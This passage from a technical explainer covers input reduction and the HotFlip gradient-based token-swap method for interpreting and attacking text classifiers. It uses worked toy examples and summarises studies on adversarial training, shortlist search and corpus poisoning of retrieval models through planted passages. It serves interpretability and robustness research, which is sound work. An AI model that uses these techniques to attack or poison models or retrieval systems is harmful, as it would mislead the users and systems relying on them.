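| Change to the selected tokens | Unnatural to the fine-tuned model | Unnatural to the instruction-following model |
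|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Replaced with a placeholder token | 0.0–3.4% | 93.3–100% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

The ranges cover six importance scores. With deletion, the instruction-following model classified 19.9 percent of sentences as unnatural when the tokens were chosen using one version of the gradient norm, but 83.8 percent when they were chosen using gradient-times-input.

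The low figures for the fine-tuned model don't answer the objection for ordinary classifiers, because the test relies on the model's own probability estimates. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the figures by arguing that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text. A classifier that doesn't detect the damage will go on labelling fragments as if they were sentences, much as Feng and colleagues described. The percentages also don't apply directly to input reduction, which deletes far more than half of most texts but starts with the least important words.

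### Tests on language models of 2025 and 2026

Current language models are sensitive to missing words. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) deleted whole classes of words from questions by fixed rules and gave the results to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mildest rule removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words, while the stricter ones kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, or only nouns and numbers. Accuracy dropped even under the mildest rule, and in the worst cases it fell to single digits under the stricter ones. Input reduction can delete so much because it tests each deletion and keeps only those that leave the output unchanged. The fragments it finds are exceptions among the many of the same length.

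How well such fragments transfer depends on how much the search deletes. Alfageeh and colleagues gave each of their six models the example prompts minimised for the other five. With output randomness set to zero, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with a mean accuracy of 78 percent. The prompt minimised for Gemma-2-9B kept about 90 tokens and worked for all five other models, while one minimised for Qwen-2.5-32B kept about 63 and worked for no other model. The tokens left after a severe reduction may be enough only for the model used in the search.

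Words that look irrelevant can still affect the newest models. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the reasoning that four Qwen and Gemma models wrote before answering. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of the next word, "complete", from 14.4 to 8.5 percent, and "significant", at 12.1 percent, replaced it. The two words already had similar probabilities, so a modest shift was enough to change which one ranked higher.

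Jiang and colleagues then asked each model whether deleting such a word would change what it wrote next. Depending on the dataset, the Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31 to 80 percent of the words that had changed the prediction, and the Gemma models for 11 to 46 percent. Human annotators agreed that 87 percent of a sample of these words were superfluous to the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also left the text intact and blanked out the model's stored representation of one influential but seemingly irrelevant word in the prompt. This raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by up to 8.9 percentage points. The result suggests that the influence of such words is more than a side effect of deleting text, so an odd word in a reduced input could be one that the model really uses.

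Overconfidence now varies between models. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 medical exam questions and added warnings that some details might be missing. GPT-5's stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy of 82 to 84 percent, while the older GPT-4o was overconfident. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information", some of the five models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. These questions were complete, grammatical texts, so the results are only indirect evidence about fragments.

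### Why a sufficient set may not be what the model relied on

Suppose the invented classifier is given "great acting, superb music", where the words have values of a of 2.0, 0.3, 1.8 and 0.1. The score is 3.2, and the prediction is "positive" with a confidence of 0.96. Input reduction deletes "music", "acting" and "superb" and returns "great". But "superb" alone would also be enough for a "positive" prediction, with a score of 0.8. In the full text, the model relies on both words, which have similar leave-one-out scores (0.19 for "great" and 0.16 for "superb"), but the reduced input contains only "great".

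*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that looks for several sufficient sets. It finds one set, masks its words, and searches the remaining text for another, repeating this until the remaining text no longer produces the prediction. In the example, it would find "great", then "superb", and then stop because the remaining words, "acting, music", score −0.6. In a real beer review that a model had rated highly for aroma, the method found three sufficient sets with no words in common.

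The reduced input may not be the smallest sufficient set either. With absolute scores, input reduction stopped at "slow truly great" because deleting "truly" changed the label to "negative". If it had gone on to delete "slow" as well, only "great" would have remained and the label would have been "positive" again. Carter and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting words one by one until none are left, even if the prediction changes, and then restoring them in reverse order until the original prediction returns. This gives the smallest sufficient set that the search passed through, although a different order of deletion might have led to a smaller one.

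A reduced input can even leave out every word that supported the prediction. "The acting is slow" shrank to nothing because "negative" is the invented classifier's default label, even though "slow", with a leave-one-out score of 0.23, supports the prediction and is the only word that does. Carter and colleagues' method returns no set in such cases, because they consider no part of the input responsible for a default decision.

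Leave-one-out scores can also miss a word the classifier relies on when another word can replace it. If a classifier used only the highest value of a in the text, deleting "superb" would change nothing and deleting "great" would lower the score by just 0.2, but deleting both would turn the prediction negative. An analyst can check whether a reduced input is the only sufficient set by deleting it from the full text and running the model on the rest. If the label stays the same, as it does for "acting, superb music", the remaining words are sufficient too.

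## HotFlip: choosing a token swap from one gradient

Input reduction only removes words, and what remains is often not a sentence. HotFlip replaces a word with another token, so the text keeps its length, and looks for the swap that changes the prediction most. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *HotFlip* to make adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They assume the attacker has full access to the model, because computing a gradient requires the model's weights.

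A text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 single-token swaps, and trying each one takes a forward pass. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them from one gradient.

### A swap written as a vector

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to numbers, but a token swap replaces one word with another, with no steps in between. To use gradients for swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, in which the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

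Suppose the invented classifier has a vocabulary of only six words: "the", "acting", "is", "truly", "great" and a new word, "dull", with the embedding (−1.0, 0). In that order, "great" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and "dull" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Replacing "great" with "dull" in "the acting is truly great" means adding

$$v = (0, 0, 0, 0, -1, 1)$$

at the fifth position and nothing at the other four.

The rate at which the loss changes as the input moves in the direction v is the directional derivative, the dot product of the gradient and v. Only two entries of v differ from zero, so only two terms remain:

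$$\nabla_x L \cdot v = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,\text{new}}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,\text{old}}}$$

Here x with the subscript "i, new" is the entry for the new token at position i, and likewise for the old token. HotFlip assumes that the loss keeps changing at this rate from the old token to the new one, as if the model were linear. It computes this first-order estimate of the change in loss for every position and every token in the vocabulary, then picks the swap with the largest estimated increase.

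Ebrahimi and colleagues compute the loss for the true label, which is also the predicted label when the model classifies a text correctly. They count an attack as a success only on correctly classified texts.

The formula becomes more familiar when written with embeddings. Slightly raising the entry for "dull" at a position adds a little of the embedding of "dull" there, so the derivative for that entry is the dot product of that embedding and the position's loss gradient. The same holds for the old token. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, use this form to attack translation models:

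$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

The estimated change in loss is the new token's dot product with the gradient minus the old token's dot product with it, which is the old token's gradient-times-input score. A token that strongly supports the label has a very negative score, so subtracting it gives a large estimated increase in loss. A replacement whose dot product with the gradient is positive raises the estimate further. If the new embedding were all zeros, only the old token's term would remain, and the estimate would match the one gradient-times-input gives for deleting the token.

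### The swap in the invented classifier

It is easiest to follow the example using the score s, whose gradient is (1, 0) at every position. For "great" and "dull", the estimate is

$$\big((-1.0, 0) - (2.0, 0)\big) \cdot (1, 0) = -3.0$$

"Dull" has the lowest a value of the six words, so it is the best replacement at every position:

| Word that "dull" replaces | Estimated change in s | Score after the swap | Label after the swap |
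|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1.1 | 1.0 | positive |
| acting | −1.3 | 0.8 | positive |
| is | −1.2 | 0.9 | positive |
| truly | −1.5 | 0.6 | positive |
| great | −3.0 | −0.9 | negative |

HotFlip replaces "great" with "dull". A forward pass on "the acting is truly dull" gives a score of −0.9, so the classifier now predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.71. No other single swap in this vocabulary would change the label. The second-best swap, replacing "great" with "the", would lower the score by 1.9 to 0.2.

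The loss gradient is (−0.11, 0) at every position and leads to the same choice. It predicts that replacing "great" with "dull" will raise the loss by 0.33, which is too low because the loss curves upwards as the score falls.

### How much computation the gradient saves

For the text of 20 tokens, HotFlip needs one forward pass and one backward pass instead of about 600,000 forward passes. It still has to compute a dot product for each of the 600,000 combinations, but doing so doesn't require running the network. A single matrix multiplication of the table of 30,000 embeddings by the 20 gradients gives all of them. In Michel and colleagues' translation models, this step took no more computation than the part of the forward pass that computes a score for each possible output word. They found the search fast enough to use during training.

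As with input reduction, the gradient is used only to pick a candidate edit. One more forward pass on the altered text shows whether the label has changed.

This saving makes the swaps slightly worse. On a conference poster about HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the gradient-based search needed one more character flip on average to fool their classifier.

### Insertions, deletions and longer edits

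Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads text character by character, so their tokens were letters, digits and punctuation marks. An attacker may also want to insert or delete characters, as people do when they mistype. HotFlip treats each insertion or deletion as a sequence of swaps.

HotFlip stores each word in a fixed number of slots, with padding after the last letter. Inserting a "T" into "you" to make "yoTu" takes two swaps, because "T" replaces "u" in the third slot and "u" replaces the padding in the fourth. Deleting the "l" of "lowered" takes seven, because the six remaining letters each move one slot left and padding fills the "d"'s old slot. The estimate for an insertion or deletion is the sum of the estimates for its swaps.

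Such sums are not directly comparable, since a run of seven swaps adds seven terms while a single flip contributes only one. HotFlip therefore divides each sum by the length of the operation's vector. Each swap puts one −1 and one +1 into the vector, so the vector for N swaps has length √(2N). The deletion in "lowered" must therefore have an estimated increase in loss √7, or about 2.6, times that of a single flip to rank equally with it.

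One edit is often not enough to change a label, so HotFlip uses beam search to find several that work together, adding one edit at a time. It scores a sequence of edits by summing their estimates, each taken from the gradient of the text as it stood just before that edit. Feng and colleagues later used beam search for input reduction too.

With a beam of ten texts and two swaps, this takes at most 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Computing exact losses in the same beam search would take up to 12 million forward passes for the 20-token text, and trying every pair of swaps would take about 171 billion.

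Madsen and colleagues point out that building an edit step by step can miss effects that only a combination produces, such as a double negative. If the first of two swaps does nothing useful by itself, it gets a low estimate, and the search may never reach the second.

### The attack on a news classifier

The original target was CharCNN-LSTM, a pre-BERT network that builds a representation of each word from its characters and then reads the words in order. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained it on AG's News, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, divided equally among four classes (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). The attack used beam search with a width of ten and could change up to 10 percent of the characters in an item. It could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, which ruled out edits such as "mood" to "moon" that would probably change the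 meaning.

Changing one character was sometimes enough to change the label. The classifier labelled an item about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township, celebrated "in a mood of optimism", as World news with 57 percent confidence. When "mood" became "mooP", the classifier labelled the item Science/Technology with 95 percent confidence. That item was an easy target because the classifier was unsure to begin with. On average, the attack changed 4.18 percent of the characters to get a wrong label with at least 50 percent confidence, or about eight characters in a 200-character item. About 80 percent of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

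These figures come from a tenth of the test set. Even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label, the attack succeeded on more than 90 percent of the items. A greedy search, which follows only one altered text at a time, did worse, especially at high confidence. An attacker who could only query the model with random character changes did much worse than the greedy search.

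They then tested whether adversarial training could protect the classifier. In this method, the developer attacks the model during training and adds the altered texts to the training data. Beam search would have been too slow for this, so they computed one gradient per text and applied the top-ranked flips at once, changing 20 percent of the characters. The comparison used the full test set, allowed only flips and set no minimum confidence. The success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack made wrong.

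| Training | Errors on unaltered items | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With altered texts from the random attack | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With altered texts from HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's texts gave the best protection and also reduced ordinary errors. But the attack still fooled the classifier on more than two thirds of the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the beam search used in testing, which was a stronger attack than the fast version used in training.

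The edits had little effect on how accurately people classified the text. Crowd workers classified 600 news items, half of them altered so that the classifier got them wrong. Their median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the clean items and 85.71 percent on the altered ones.

The classifier was so much more sensitive than the people because it works at the character level. It computes a separate representation for any string, and a single edit can move that representation close to that of a different word. After "local" became "loral", the nearest word was "moral". After "past" became "pas!t", the nearest words were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". A model that looks up whole words would instead treat every misspelling as the same unknown token.

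### Swapping whole words under three constraints

The derivation works for any kind of token, so HotFlip can also swap whole words. The trouble is that changing a word usually changes what the text says. If "good" becomes "bad" in "this was a good movie", a sentiment classifier ought to change its label, and an attacker has shown no fault in it. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a word swap only under three constraints:

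1. The cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings must exceed 0.8. This measure is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.
2. Both words must be the same part of speech.
3. The old word must not be a stop word, because it is hard to replace words such as "the" and keep the sentence grammatical. For the same reason, the new word must not be another form of the old one.

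Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With one or two swaps per sentence, they could make only 41 adversarial examples, 2 percent of the correctly classified test items. Some of these expose odd behaviour. One review says that "enigma" is a good name for a movie "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Replacing "good" with "terrific" made the classifier get this plainly negative sentence wrong. In another review, replacing "intriguing" with "interesting" also caused an error. They concluded that such examples are too rare to be much of a threat to word-level models.

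The low number is partly due to the constraints, so it is weak evidence that the model was robust. The search could replace a word only with a close neighbour of the same part of speech, and most words have few of those. In the invented classifier, the embeddings of "great" and "dull" point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1 and the first constraint would forbid the swap that changed the label.

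An analyst who wants to know which words a classifier relies on has less reason to preserve the meaning. Changing "great" to "dull" is useful for that purpose, even though the classifier is right to change its label. The ban on stop words can hide what the analyst is looking for, because if a classifier relied heavily on "the", the constrained version of HotFlip could not reveal it.

TextAttack reproduces the word-level attack with the three constraints and a beam of ten. Its stop-word ban has no effect on input reduction but works here because HotFlip swaps words. The library also limits the attack to two words per text, a rule based on Ebrahimi and colleagues' description of their results as 41 examples "with one or two flips". It omits the ban on swapping a word for another form of the same word.

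### How AllenNLP Interpret turned the attack into a diagnostic

Wallace and colleagues included HotFlip in their 2019 toolkit, AllenNLP Interpret, to explain predictions. They describe it as a way to answer a "sensitivity question" about how the prediction would change if certain words were different. Like the toolkit's saliency maps, their version uses the loss for the predicted label, so it also works on texts that the model gets wrong or that have no known label.

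The documentation for AllenNLP's *hotflip* module sets out the procedure:

1. Compute the loss gradient of every token.
2. Find the token with the largest gradient norm, leaving out any that the method has already replaced.
3. Replace it with the token that has the best first-order estimate at that position.
4. Run the model on the altered text. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to step 1.

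The module drops the constraints on meaning. By default, it can replace any token, including stop words, except some punctuation marks and special tokens such as padding. Replacements must consist of letters and digits. In Wallace and colleagues' example, a sentiment classifier labels this review positive: "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!" HotFlip replaces "anyone" with "inadequate", and the label changes to negative. The new sentence is ungrammatical. Ebrahimi and colleagues' constraints would have excluded the swap because the two words differ in meaning and part of speech.

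Wallace and colleagues also added a targeted version, which computes the loss for the label the analyst wants the model to predict and searches for swaps that lower it. With only two labels, the goal is the same as in the untargeted version, because any swap that changes the prediction produces the other label. The targeted version matters when there are many possible outputs. For example, an analyst could search for the swaps that make a language model fill a gap in a sentence with "she".

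Models such as BERT represent the same word differently in different sentences, so these representations provide no fixed table of embeddings to search. Wallace and colleagues instead took the candidates' embeddings from the last layer before the model starts to combine words with their context. The gradient still reflects the rest of the sentence because it passes back through all the later layers. If a model builds its embeddings from characters, the module first has to compute a table, which by default includes at most 5,000 words, so the best replacement may be missing.

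AllenNLP's developers stopped supporting the library in December 2022 and were looking for someone to take over the Interpret component. HotFlip is also available in Google's model-inspection tool LIT. LIT's *Components and Features* guide describes it as a search for minimal token substitutions that change a prediction. HotFlip's estimate has stayed in use longer in methods that search for new inputs, including those in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) and *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024).

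### Choosing the position before the replacement

In the original HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues compare all combinations of position and replacement and take the best one. AllenNLP's version first chooses the position by its gradient norm, then looks for a replacement. Choosing the position this way ignores which token is there now and which tokens could replace it, although the size of the estimate depends on both.

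In "the acting is truly great", all five gradient norms are equal, so the token to replace again depends on how the program breaks ties. If it takes the first position, it replaces "the" with "dull". The score falls from 2.1 to 1.0, and the label stays "positive". The norms are still equal, and the program may not replace the same token twice, so it replaces "acting" next. This gives "dull dull is truly great", which scores −0.3 and is labeled "negative". AllenNLP's rule therefore needed two swaps to change the label and didn't replace "great", while the original search needed only one swap, at "great".

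Even when one position clearly has the longest gradient, AllenNLP's rule can make a bad choice by starting there. Suppose a variant of the classifier gives the last word 1.5 times the weight of the others. For "great acting, superb music, but dull", with the a values used before, the score is 1.8 and the label is "positive". The gradient is longest at the last position, so the rule starts by replacing "dull". But if "dull" has the lowest a value in the vocabulary, any other word there raises the score and makes the classifier more confident in "positive". The original search would replace "great" with "dull", which lowers the score by 3.0 and changes the label in one swap.

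## What a HotFlip swap shows, and how accurate its estimate is

A forward pass shows whether a HotFlip swap changed the label. Another swap might have changed the prediction more, because HotFlip compares its hundreds of thousands of candidates only by their first-order estimates. The label may have changed because the classifier relied on the old token or because it reacts strongly to the new one, and the forward pass doesn't show which.

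### Long jumps between embeddings

A gradient describes how the loss changes close to the current embedding. A swap jumps to the embedding of another token, which may be far away, and the loss can curve in between. Let g be the loss gradient at the position, δ the new embedding minus the old one, and H the table of second derivatives. A better approximation than HotFlip's is then

$$L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}} \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

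HotFlip uses only g · δ. For jumps in a given direction, the term it leaves out grows with the square of the distance.

In the invented classifier, the score s is linear, so the estimated change in s is always exact. The loss is curved, so its estimate is less accurate. Replacing "great" with "dull" raises the loss by 1.13, but the estimate is 0.33. This error doesn't change which swap is chosen, because the loss always rises as s falls. The swap that lowers s the most therefore also raises the loss the most.

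A curve in the score itself can cause larger errors in the estimate. In a variant of the classifier, each word adds a²/2 to the score instead of a. "Great" still adds 2.0, and "the acting is truly great" scores 1.2. The gradient with respect to a word's a value now equals that value, which is 2.0 for "great" and 0.1 for "the". The table also includes a new word, "good", with an a value of 1.8.

| Swap | Distance | Estimated change in s | Actual change in s |
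|---|---|---|---|
| great → good | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| great → the | 1.9 | −3.80 | −2.00 |
| great → dull | 3.0 | −6.00 | −1.50 |
| the → dull | 1.1 | −0.11 | +0.50 |
| the → great | 1.9 | +0.19 | +2.00 |

The estimate for the short jump to "good" is nearly right. Among the longer jumps, HotFlip would choose to replace "great" with "dull", although replacing "great" with "the" lowers the score more. The estimate for replacing "the" with "dull" has the wrong sign, and the estimate for replacing "the" with "great" is about a tenth of the actual change. In this variant, the error is always half the squared distance.

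In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) attribute the errors in real models to the distance between tokens in embedding space. They used first-order estimates to search ten language models for glitch tokens, which a model fails to repeat when asked to. Their search considers only the 32 tokens closest to the current one. When they included more distant tokens, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens among the first 1,000 it checked. This fits their explanation but is indirect evidence, because glitch tokens also tend to cluster in embedding space, so a search that stays close to one would find others even if its estimates were no better.

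Estimates can be quite accurate when the change is simpler than a swap. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, solving eight school maths problems. The test shrank one token's internal vector in one layer by a chosen fraction and measured how much less probable the answer became. Among the tokens and layers with the largest effects, the median result was within about 10 percent of the first-order prediction. A swap is more complex because it usually changes the vector's direction too.

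### How accurate the estimates were in experiments

*Make Text Unlearnable* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2023) comes closest to measuring the estimate's accuracy on an ordinary text classifier. Li, Liu and Gao searched for swaps that lower the loss because they wanted to alter people's posts so that nobody could usefully train a model on them. Their classifier was an LSTM, a type of network older than BERT, that labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

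| State of the classifier | Loss before | Loss after | Actual change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained on reviews with a symbol that reveals the label | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| The same, another measurement | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates had the right sign but were between 11 and 306 times too small. Three measurements on a model in such unusual states provide little evidence of how large the error typically is. The formula also leaves out the old word's term, which doesn't change the order of replacements at one position but may partly explain why the estimates were too small.

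When choosing a swap, ranking the candidate tokens correctly matters more than estimating the exact size of each one's effect. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compares the gradient's ranking with the true ranking for retrieval models, which find the passages that best match a search query. An attacker can plant a passage of meaningless text and swap its tokens until it turns up for many queries. The gradient ranked the best replacement first 9 percent of the time and in the top ten 58 percent of the time. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, ten random picks would include the best one about once in 3,000 attempts. The gradient is therefore much better than chance at narrowing down the candidates, but its first choice is usually not the best one.

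Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) got a less favourable result in *ADAPT* for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a single feature, a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to match a recognisable pattern, such as text about magnets. For 50 features, they revisited earlier searches and tested swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. The swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over those 1,024 ranks, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks.

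The even spread is less bad than it looks, because all 1,024 candidates came from the top half percent of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements were at better ranks. The gradient can apparently separate promising tokens from the rest but is poor at ordering the promising ones. Cardoso and colleagues also drew candidates from the model's own predictions of likely words. The gradient ranked some improvements in that set near the bottom, and most of those were punctuation and formatting tokens.

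### Shortlisting by gradient and choosing by forward pass

The usual fix is to use the gradient only to make a shortlist. The program takes the 50 or so replacements with the best estimates, runs the model on each altered text, and keeps the replacement that actually changes the loss most. If none improves on the current text, it keeps the current token. AllenNLP's version of HotFlip tries only one replacement per step and keeps it even if the classifier has become more confident in the original label.

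In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how the length of the shortlist affects the attack. They attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by picking 30 percent of the positions in Wikipedia passages at random and looking for the most damaging token at each. The model's loss reached 8.91 with a shortlist of one and 11.65 with a shortlist of 100. Each additional candidate added 0.22 to the loss between one and five candidates, but only 0.01 between 50 and 100.

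As a control, random tokens were put into another copy of the passage at the same positions the attack had changed. GPT-2's loss was 3.92 on the original text, 11.03 after the attack with a shortlist of 50, and 8.52 after the random swaps. The random swaps therefore raised the loss about 65 percent as much as the attack did. In five other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the attack raised the loss by 1.2 to 2.3 more than random swaps did.

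The random swaps raised the loss so much partly because a language model predicts every token in the passage, apparently including the inserted ones, and random tokens are hard to predict. A classifier predicts only a label, so random swaps should generally affect its loss less.

Chan and colleagues' control shows that the choice of token matters beyond the choice of position. It doesn't show how much the gradient contributed, because the attack also used forward passes to pick the best of 50 candidates, while the control used a single random token. The loss of 8.91 with a shortlist of one suggests that the token the gradient ranked highest was not much better than a random one. But that figure comes from a separate run, in which the attack may have made fewer swaps because it rejected any that didn't raise the loss.

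Su and colleagues isolated the gradient's effect by comparing two searches that differed only in whether they chose candidates by gradient or at random. At each step, both searches picked a random position, tested a set of candidates by forward pass and kept the best. In one experiment, the random search needed 900 candidates per step to match the gradient search with 30. With 150 candidates each, the gradient search produced a passage that reached the top 20 results for 66 percent of queries on the retrieval model ANCE, compared with 31 percent for the random search. The advantage was small where the attack was very easy (91 against 80 percent on Contriever) or very hard (2.0 against 1.7 percent on one version of DPR).

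Spreading the shortlist over the text also helps. Su and colleagues tried the best five candidates for each of the passage's 30 positions, instead of 150 candidates for one position. The number of forward passes per step stayed the same, and the success rate on ANCE rose from 66 to 81 percent. For a classifier, trying five candidates per position in a 20-token text would take 100 forward passes, compared with about 600,000 for an exhaustive search.

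A search with a shortlist can miss a swap that changes the label, because that swap may rank too low to be included. Any label change the search does find has been confirmed by the forward pass. A shortlist is also little help when the gradient ranks the good candidates too low, as can happen if a developer has deliberately altered the gradients.

### Three explanations for a change of label

In AllenNLP's example review, replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changed the label from positive to negative. One could conclude that the classifier relied on "anyone", but there are three possible explanations:

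- **The old word mattered.** The classifier treated "anyone" as a sign of a positive review, and the swap removed it.
- **The new word is powerful.** "Inadequate" pushes the prediction towards negative wherever it stands.
- **The position is sensitive.** The classifier gives extra weight to whatever stands there, for instance because it is near the end of the text.

More than one of these can be true at once. The example shows how sensitive the prediction is to a word change, which is what Wallace and colleagues were asking about, but it does not show what "anyone" contributed to the original prediction.

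HotFlip's estimate gives a first indication of how much each word contributes to the change, because it has a separate term for each. When "dull" replaces "great" in the original invented classifier, losing "great" lowers the score by 2.0 and adding "dull" lowers it by another 1.0, so two thirds of the change comes from the old word. With a real model, both parts are only first-order estimates, and this split assumes that an embedding of zeros is neutral.

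The search also favours new words with a large effect, because it can choose the most extreme of perhaps 30,000 replacements, whereas the old word has to be one of the 20 or so in the text. The new word will therefore often account for most of the change, especially in AllenNLP's version, which ignores the old word when it picks the position.

Suppose the invented classifier's vocabulary also contains "awful", with an a value of −3.0. AllenNLP's version, working from left to right, again starts with "the" and replaces it with "awful". "Awful acting is truly great" scores −1.0, so the label changes after a single swap. An analyst who assumed the replaced word was the important one would conclude that the classifier relies on "the".

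### Controls that tell the explanations apart

Four further tests, each using only forward passes, distinguish that swap from the original HotFlip's, which replaced "great" with "dull" before "awful" was available.

| Test | "the" → "awful" | "great" → "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | −1.0, negative | −0.9, negative |
| Delete the old word | 2.0, positive | 0.1, positive |
| Replace the old word with a neutral one (a = 0) | 2.0, positive | 0.1, positive |
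| Replace the old word with each of the other five words | positive all five times | positive four times out of five |
| Put the new word at each of the other four positions | negative all four times | positive all four times |

Deleting "the" lowers the score by only 0.1, so the old word hardly mattered. "Awful" makes the label negative at every position, so the new word is responsible. "Dull" changes the label only when it replaces "great". Deleting "great" removes most of the score but leaves the label positive, so the swap changed the label by both removing "great" and adding "dull". Labels alone would not show how much "great" mattered, so the controls should also record the score or confidence.

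**Deletion and neutral replacement** both test the old word. A neutral replacement, unlike deletion, keeps the text's length and can keep it grammatical, as "people" would in the "anyone" example, but it is hard to find a word that is neutral to the model. The mask token, a placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its original training, is another option, although a classifier may react to the placeholder itself. If both tests lower the confidence by a similar amount, the old word is the likely reason.

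**Random replacement** tests whether the label change required that particular new word. If most random words at that position also change the label, it did not, and either the old word mattered or the position is sensitive. Deletion can help show which. If deleting the old word also changes the label, the classifier probably relied on that word. If deleting it leaves the label unchanged, the classifier is reacting to whatever word is put in its place.

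Making the same swap at another position tests the effect of position more directly. In the variant of the classifier that gives the last word 1.5 times the weight of the others, a swap at the end of the text changes the score 1.5 times as much as the same swap anywhere else. With a real model, an analyst can put the same set of random words at several positions and compare how much the confidence varies at each.

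Replacing a token with one of similar meaning is a stricter test of sensitivity, because the output should change little. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) proposes this test for models that only return text. It replaces a token with its nearest neighbours and checks whether the outputs change more than they vary when the original prompt is run repeatedly. The repeated runs are unnecessary for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same text.

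**Moving the new word** into other sentences tests how often it can change the label. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They defined a word's flip capability as the share of correctly classified sentences in which it can change the label by replacing one other word. For BERT classifiers, they used gradients to find promising swaps and confirmed them with forward passes. They stopped after a fixed number of failures in a row, so the results are lower bounds.

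Some words were especially effective at changing a classifier's label. Adding "online" to business news, for example, repeatedly made a classifier label it as technology news. Xu and colleagues then built an attack that could replace one word per text, choosing from the 50 words with the highest flip capability. It succeeded on 82.7 percent of news items and 93.5 percent of film reviews.

They also found that 95 percent of all words could change the label of at least 6.5 percent of sentences. It is unlikely that nearly every word is powerful, so many of these labels probably changed because the old word was removed. Flip capability counts a sentence if inserting the new word at any one position changes the label, even if it replaces the sentence's most important word. To judge the power of a word such as "inadequate", an analyst should therefore compare its flip capability with that of ordinary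 words.

Xu and colleagues' search procedure helps to separate the effect of losing the old word from the effect of adding the new one. It first replaces the old word with the mask token and runs the model, which measures the effect of the loss. It then uses the gradient at the mask to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary word there. This takes one forward and one backward pass per position, so a 20-word text needs 20 of each, while HotFlip needs only one of each for the whole text.

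When HotFlip makes several swaps before the label changes, some of them may have contributed nothing. Undoing the swaps one at a time shows which ones the change of label depends on. Before "awful" was added to the vocabulary, AllenNLP's version turned the example text into "dull dull is truly great", with a score of −0.3. Restoring "the" raises the score to 0.8, and restoring "acting" raises it to 1.0, so both swaps were necessary, although neither of the replaced words had contributed much to the original prediction.

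## Why gradients can change while predictions stay the same

A classifier's gradients describe how its outputs would change if a token's embedding moved slightly. The classifier makes predictions only on real texts, which never contain these moved embeddings, so a developer can change the gradients without changing any prediction.

### Any slope at isolated points

A classifier with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 30,000 embeddings, which are isolated points in a space that usually has hundreds of dimensions. Real text never produces an input between these points. Training lowers the loss at the points and a test set measures accuracy at some of them, but neither directly constrains the gradient there.

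Likewise, you can draw a smooth curve through dots on a sheet of paper and choose the angle at which it crosses each one. Whitney's extension theorem generalizes this. *Computing minimal interpolants in $C^{1,1}(\mathbb{R}^d)$* (Herbert-Voss, Hirn and McCollum, 2014) states a version for functions whose gradient changes at a limited rate. If you choose a value and a gradient for each point in a list, and your choices meet two compatibility conditions, then a smooth function exists with exactly those values and gradients. The conditions are always met when the list is finite.

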